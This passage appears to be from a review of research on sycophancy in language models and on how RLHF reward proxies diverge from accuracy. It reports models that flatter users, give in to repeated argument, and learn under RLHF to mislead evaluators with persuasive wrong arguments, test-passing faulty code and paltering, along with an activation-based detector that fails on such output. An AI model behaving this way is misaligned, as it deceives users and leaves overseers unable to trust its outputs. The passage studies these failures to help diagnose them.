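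People also tend to choose sycophantic systems when they can compare them with others. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, so the preference seems to reflect how the conversation felt.

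*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) provides contrary evidence about stronger flattery. It compared five levels of support, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell for the two most flattering levels. Perceived warmth also generally peaked at the affirmative level, where the response supported the user but kept some balance. The decline was milder in some scenarios about close relationships.

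If ratings peak at moderate support, even strong selection for high ratings should produce moderately supportive answers rather than extreme flattery. An experiment that compares only two levels of support cannot detect such a peak.

The most detailed recent study found a plateau instead. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with three different sets of instructions. One set told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two called for mild or strong sycophancy. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. The table shows the ratings for each version, on five-point scales and adjusted for differences between participants, and its accuracy in a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued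 for a wrong answer.

| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to accuracy-first | Satisfaction, relative to accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version was the most accurate and got the lowest ratings. Among the other three, which included the default and a version that almost always gave in, accuracy fell by 51 points but ratings did not differ significantly. The negative relation between accuracy and approval therefore depends on one version out of four.

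It also combines two different tasks. The discussion topics had no correct answers, so nobody rated an accurate reply below an inaccurate one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the accuracy-first version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final text did not differ significantly between versions. These results suggest that approval is a poor guide to accuracy under pressure, but they do not show that people prefer wrong answers.

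### Reward models

A reward model can inherit its raters' mistakes, and its developer can test it on thousands of controlled pairs. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended random confidence scores to answers from a standard test set, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one for its prompt. When the worse answer claimed high confidence and the better one low confidence, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

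If a bonus for confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, a confident correct answer still outscores a confident wrong one. In the four-answer example, an equal bonus of two points would give them scores of 7 and 5, and strong selection would end with confident correct answers. The bonus would do harm on questions where the model has no correct answer to offer, because selection would replace hedged mistakes with confident ones. The failure in the example requires a larger bonus for wrong answers, and counting which version wins does not measure the size of the bonus.

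Training results fit an equal bonus fairly well. Leng and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, and tested them on six sets of questions. The models generally became more accurate, but their stated confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

The researchers then retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the larger model's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The smaller gap is good evidence that the original reward model's treatment of confidence had caused part of the miscalibration.

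Reward models also make mistakes that their raters do not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature and changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and their majority preference was the standard. Four reward models and three commercial language models judged the same pairs.

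The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model, so that model tended to score answers higher for features that people slightly disliked. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. This is direct evidence of a proxy that ranks answers in the wrong order, though only for pairs that differ mainly in one exaggerated feature.

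The same features may be reasonable clues to quality in ordinary answers. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained any. Jargon may go with expertise in such data, so a model can learn a real association and misapply it to answers that have more jargon but no more expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, which reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

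Flattery followed a different pattern, in which people and the reward models chose the more sycophantic answer about half of the time, while the commercial language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with these language models to save money or avoid human bias could therefore make the reward favour flattery more.

### How often rewards favour a false belief

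Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on clear factual errors, which the tests of exaggerated flattery did not involve. In their prompts, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges the model's earlier answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

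On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, so reward and truth covary negatively. On the rest, the reward favours the correction. The split was similar for all three reward models, though the share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. An average over all prompts could therefore favour the correction even though weak optimization already increases agreement with a falsehood on a minority of them.

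The team obtained the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to put factual accuracy first. They note that the supportive answers may also have been more encouraging or assertive, and that the reward models may have favoured that style. The 30–40% figure is a share of prompts, so a tiny difference in average reward counts as much as a large one.

Next they tested whether the difference predicts the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by which group had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-n to another model's answers. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others.

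The covariance identities guarantee part of this result, because the same reward model both divided the prompts and selected the answers. On average, the difference in means also carried over to another model's answers, and a few very high scores did not reverse the trend at large n, although neither outcome was guaranteed.

The team also compared a model before and after PPO training and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison is weaker support because the team used an existing trained model, which apparently learned from a different reward.

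### Training that raises approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on different rewards and then had people judge their outputs. For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The team trained one version on a general reward model, built from public votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and another on a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments. They rewarded a second model of the same size for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people who check programs mostly write simple tests.

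They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know which version had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions with known correct answers.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
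|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but the wrong answers became more convincing. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so they are unaffected by any change in which questions the model failed. As a check, the team also trained on correctness itself. Correctness then improved and the model misled evaluators far less often, so the training procedure was not the cause of the misleading answers.

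The arguments and programs suggest how this happened. When the original question-answering model defended a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests.

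This is strong evidence that approval can rise without correctness and that training can increase the overrating of wrong answers. For the task-specific reward, one of the three tested, the figures also suggest that evaluators approved correct answers less often than wrong ones after training. They were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, and they approved 65.1% of the wrong answers to questions that both versions got wrong. If that approval rate held for all wrong answers, then evaluators approved correct answers less often, unless fewer than about 22% of the model's answers were correct. Such a low share is unlikely with only two options. Before training, the same calculation implies that evaluators approved correct answers more often than wrong ones, as long as more than about 11% were correct.

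The covariance of approval and correctness therefore seems to have changed sign during training, as it does in the four-answer example. With 250 questions, the 58.5% figure has a standard error of about three points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The covariance also compares answers to different questions, while training compares answers to the same question, and evaluators may have done especially badly on certain passages. The programming results show no sign of a reversal, because the figures imply that evaluators still approved more than half of the correct programs and 47.9% of the wrong ones.

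Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, so a few careless evaluators cannot explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on that output, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. However, all evaluators worked under a time limit and might have caught more errors with more time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but their method did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A detector's success on deliberately planted errors is therefore poor evidence that it will work on errors produced by training for approval.

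Later work has found a similar pattern in other kinds of text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase over the starting model. On a test about products for sale, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). The rise in both approval and misleading language supports the view that training failed, but it does not show whether the misleading responses were the ones with the highest ratings.

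*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the study by Wen and colleagues as its closest precedent and applies the idea to invented references. Raters can only tell whether an answer that looks well sourced really is by checking its references, and the paper argues that preference data is collected without this expensive step. This is a plausible reason why errors in approval would be largest for the worst answers, since skipping the check makes no difference to an answer whose references are real.

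Accuracy rose in the experiments of Leng and colleagues, so training on an imperfect preference reward does not always leave correctness unchanged. One difference is that their questions mostly had short answers that anyone with the key could verify, while the evaluators in the passage-reading task had three minutes to judge an argument about a text of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Approval probably tracks correctness better when mistakes are easy to see.

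### How far up the scores the experiments reach

Almost all these experiments measure ordinary answers, while the results on heavy-tailed errors concern extreme scores. In the earlier model where V = W − 0.2X, selecting the top 10% by score helps, but selecting the top 0.1% does harm. A random sample of 300 answers, as in the expert checks by Hosking and colleagues, contains about three from the top 1% and has about a one-in-four chance of containing any from the top 0.1%.

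Human ratings are also limited by their scale. Two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, and a yes-or-no verdict is coarser still. If true value is also measured on a bounded scale, the errors are bounded and cannot have heavy tails. Experiments that use these ratings can show which answers receive the top rating, but not what happens when errors grow without limit. When most answers get the top rating, as in *Machine Bullshit*, the ratings cannot rank those answers against each other.

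Reward models are a better place to look because their scores have no fixed maximum. Shapira and colleagues calculated the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting answers for values of β up to 100. But each group had only 64 answers, so at high β the average depends almost entirely on the group's highest score, and the calculation in effect compares two answers per prompt. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, but this does not show whether the highest scores belong to bad answers.

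Training can reach answers that random sampling would almost never produce. The study by Wen and colleagues therefore examines stronger optimization than the rating experiments do, but it reports human judgments only before and after training. Correctness could have risen early and then fallen, or stayed flat throughout. A developer would need to know which happened to decide when to stop training.

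A more direct test would generate many thousands of answers to each prompt and have experts check only those with the highest scores. This would take a few dozen expert judgements to examine answers in the top 0.1%, whereas checking answers at random would take about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including even one of them.

### Deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals in the later stages of training. This explanation is consistent with a proxy that rewards immediate approval at the expense of value. But OpenAI gave it after the event, and without a controlled comparison, the effect of those signals can't be separated from that of other changes in the update.

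User complaints are an unreliable way to correct sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users complained that praise for everything made the system's feedback worthless, but only about 1.29% of the discussions reported a problem with trust. Others welcomed the behaviour, and some used the system as an accessible source of emotional support. The discussions came only from people who chose to write about the subject, so the percentage is not an estimate of how ordinary users feel.

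In Naveed and Fain's more recent study, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where a neutral model would score about 50%. The researchers also described 1,591 personal conflicts to the model from each side, and in 24.6% of them it told both sides that they were not in the wrong. When users said that they liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties.

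It kept to correct factual answers more often when the pressure was brief. Even for the strongly sycophantic version, a suggested wrong answer led to an incorrect change in at most 9.7% of cases, and a simple challenge in at most 15.4%. Repeated argument was far more effective, leaving the default version with a final accuracy of 59.6%. A test with a single challenge would therefore miss much of the problem in longer conversations.

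Naveed and Fain did not test a version of the model from before preference training, so their results don't show whether raters' approval caused this agreement. GPT-5.4-mini is also small, and larger models may behave differently. Still, the accuracy-first instructions raised its accuracy under repeated argument by 22 points, while its score on ordinary exam questions barely changed, at 53% compared with 54%. The default's weakness under pressure was therefore not simply a lack of knowledge.
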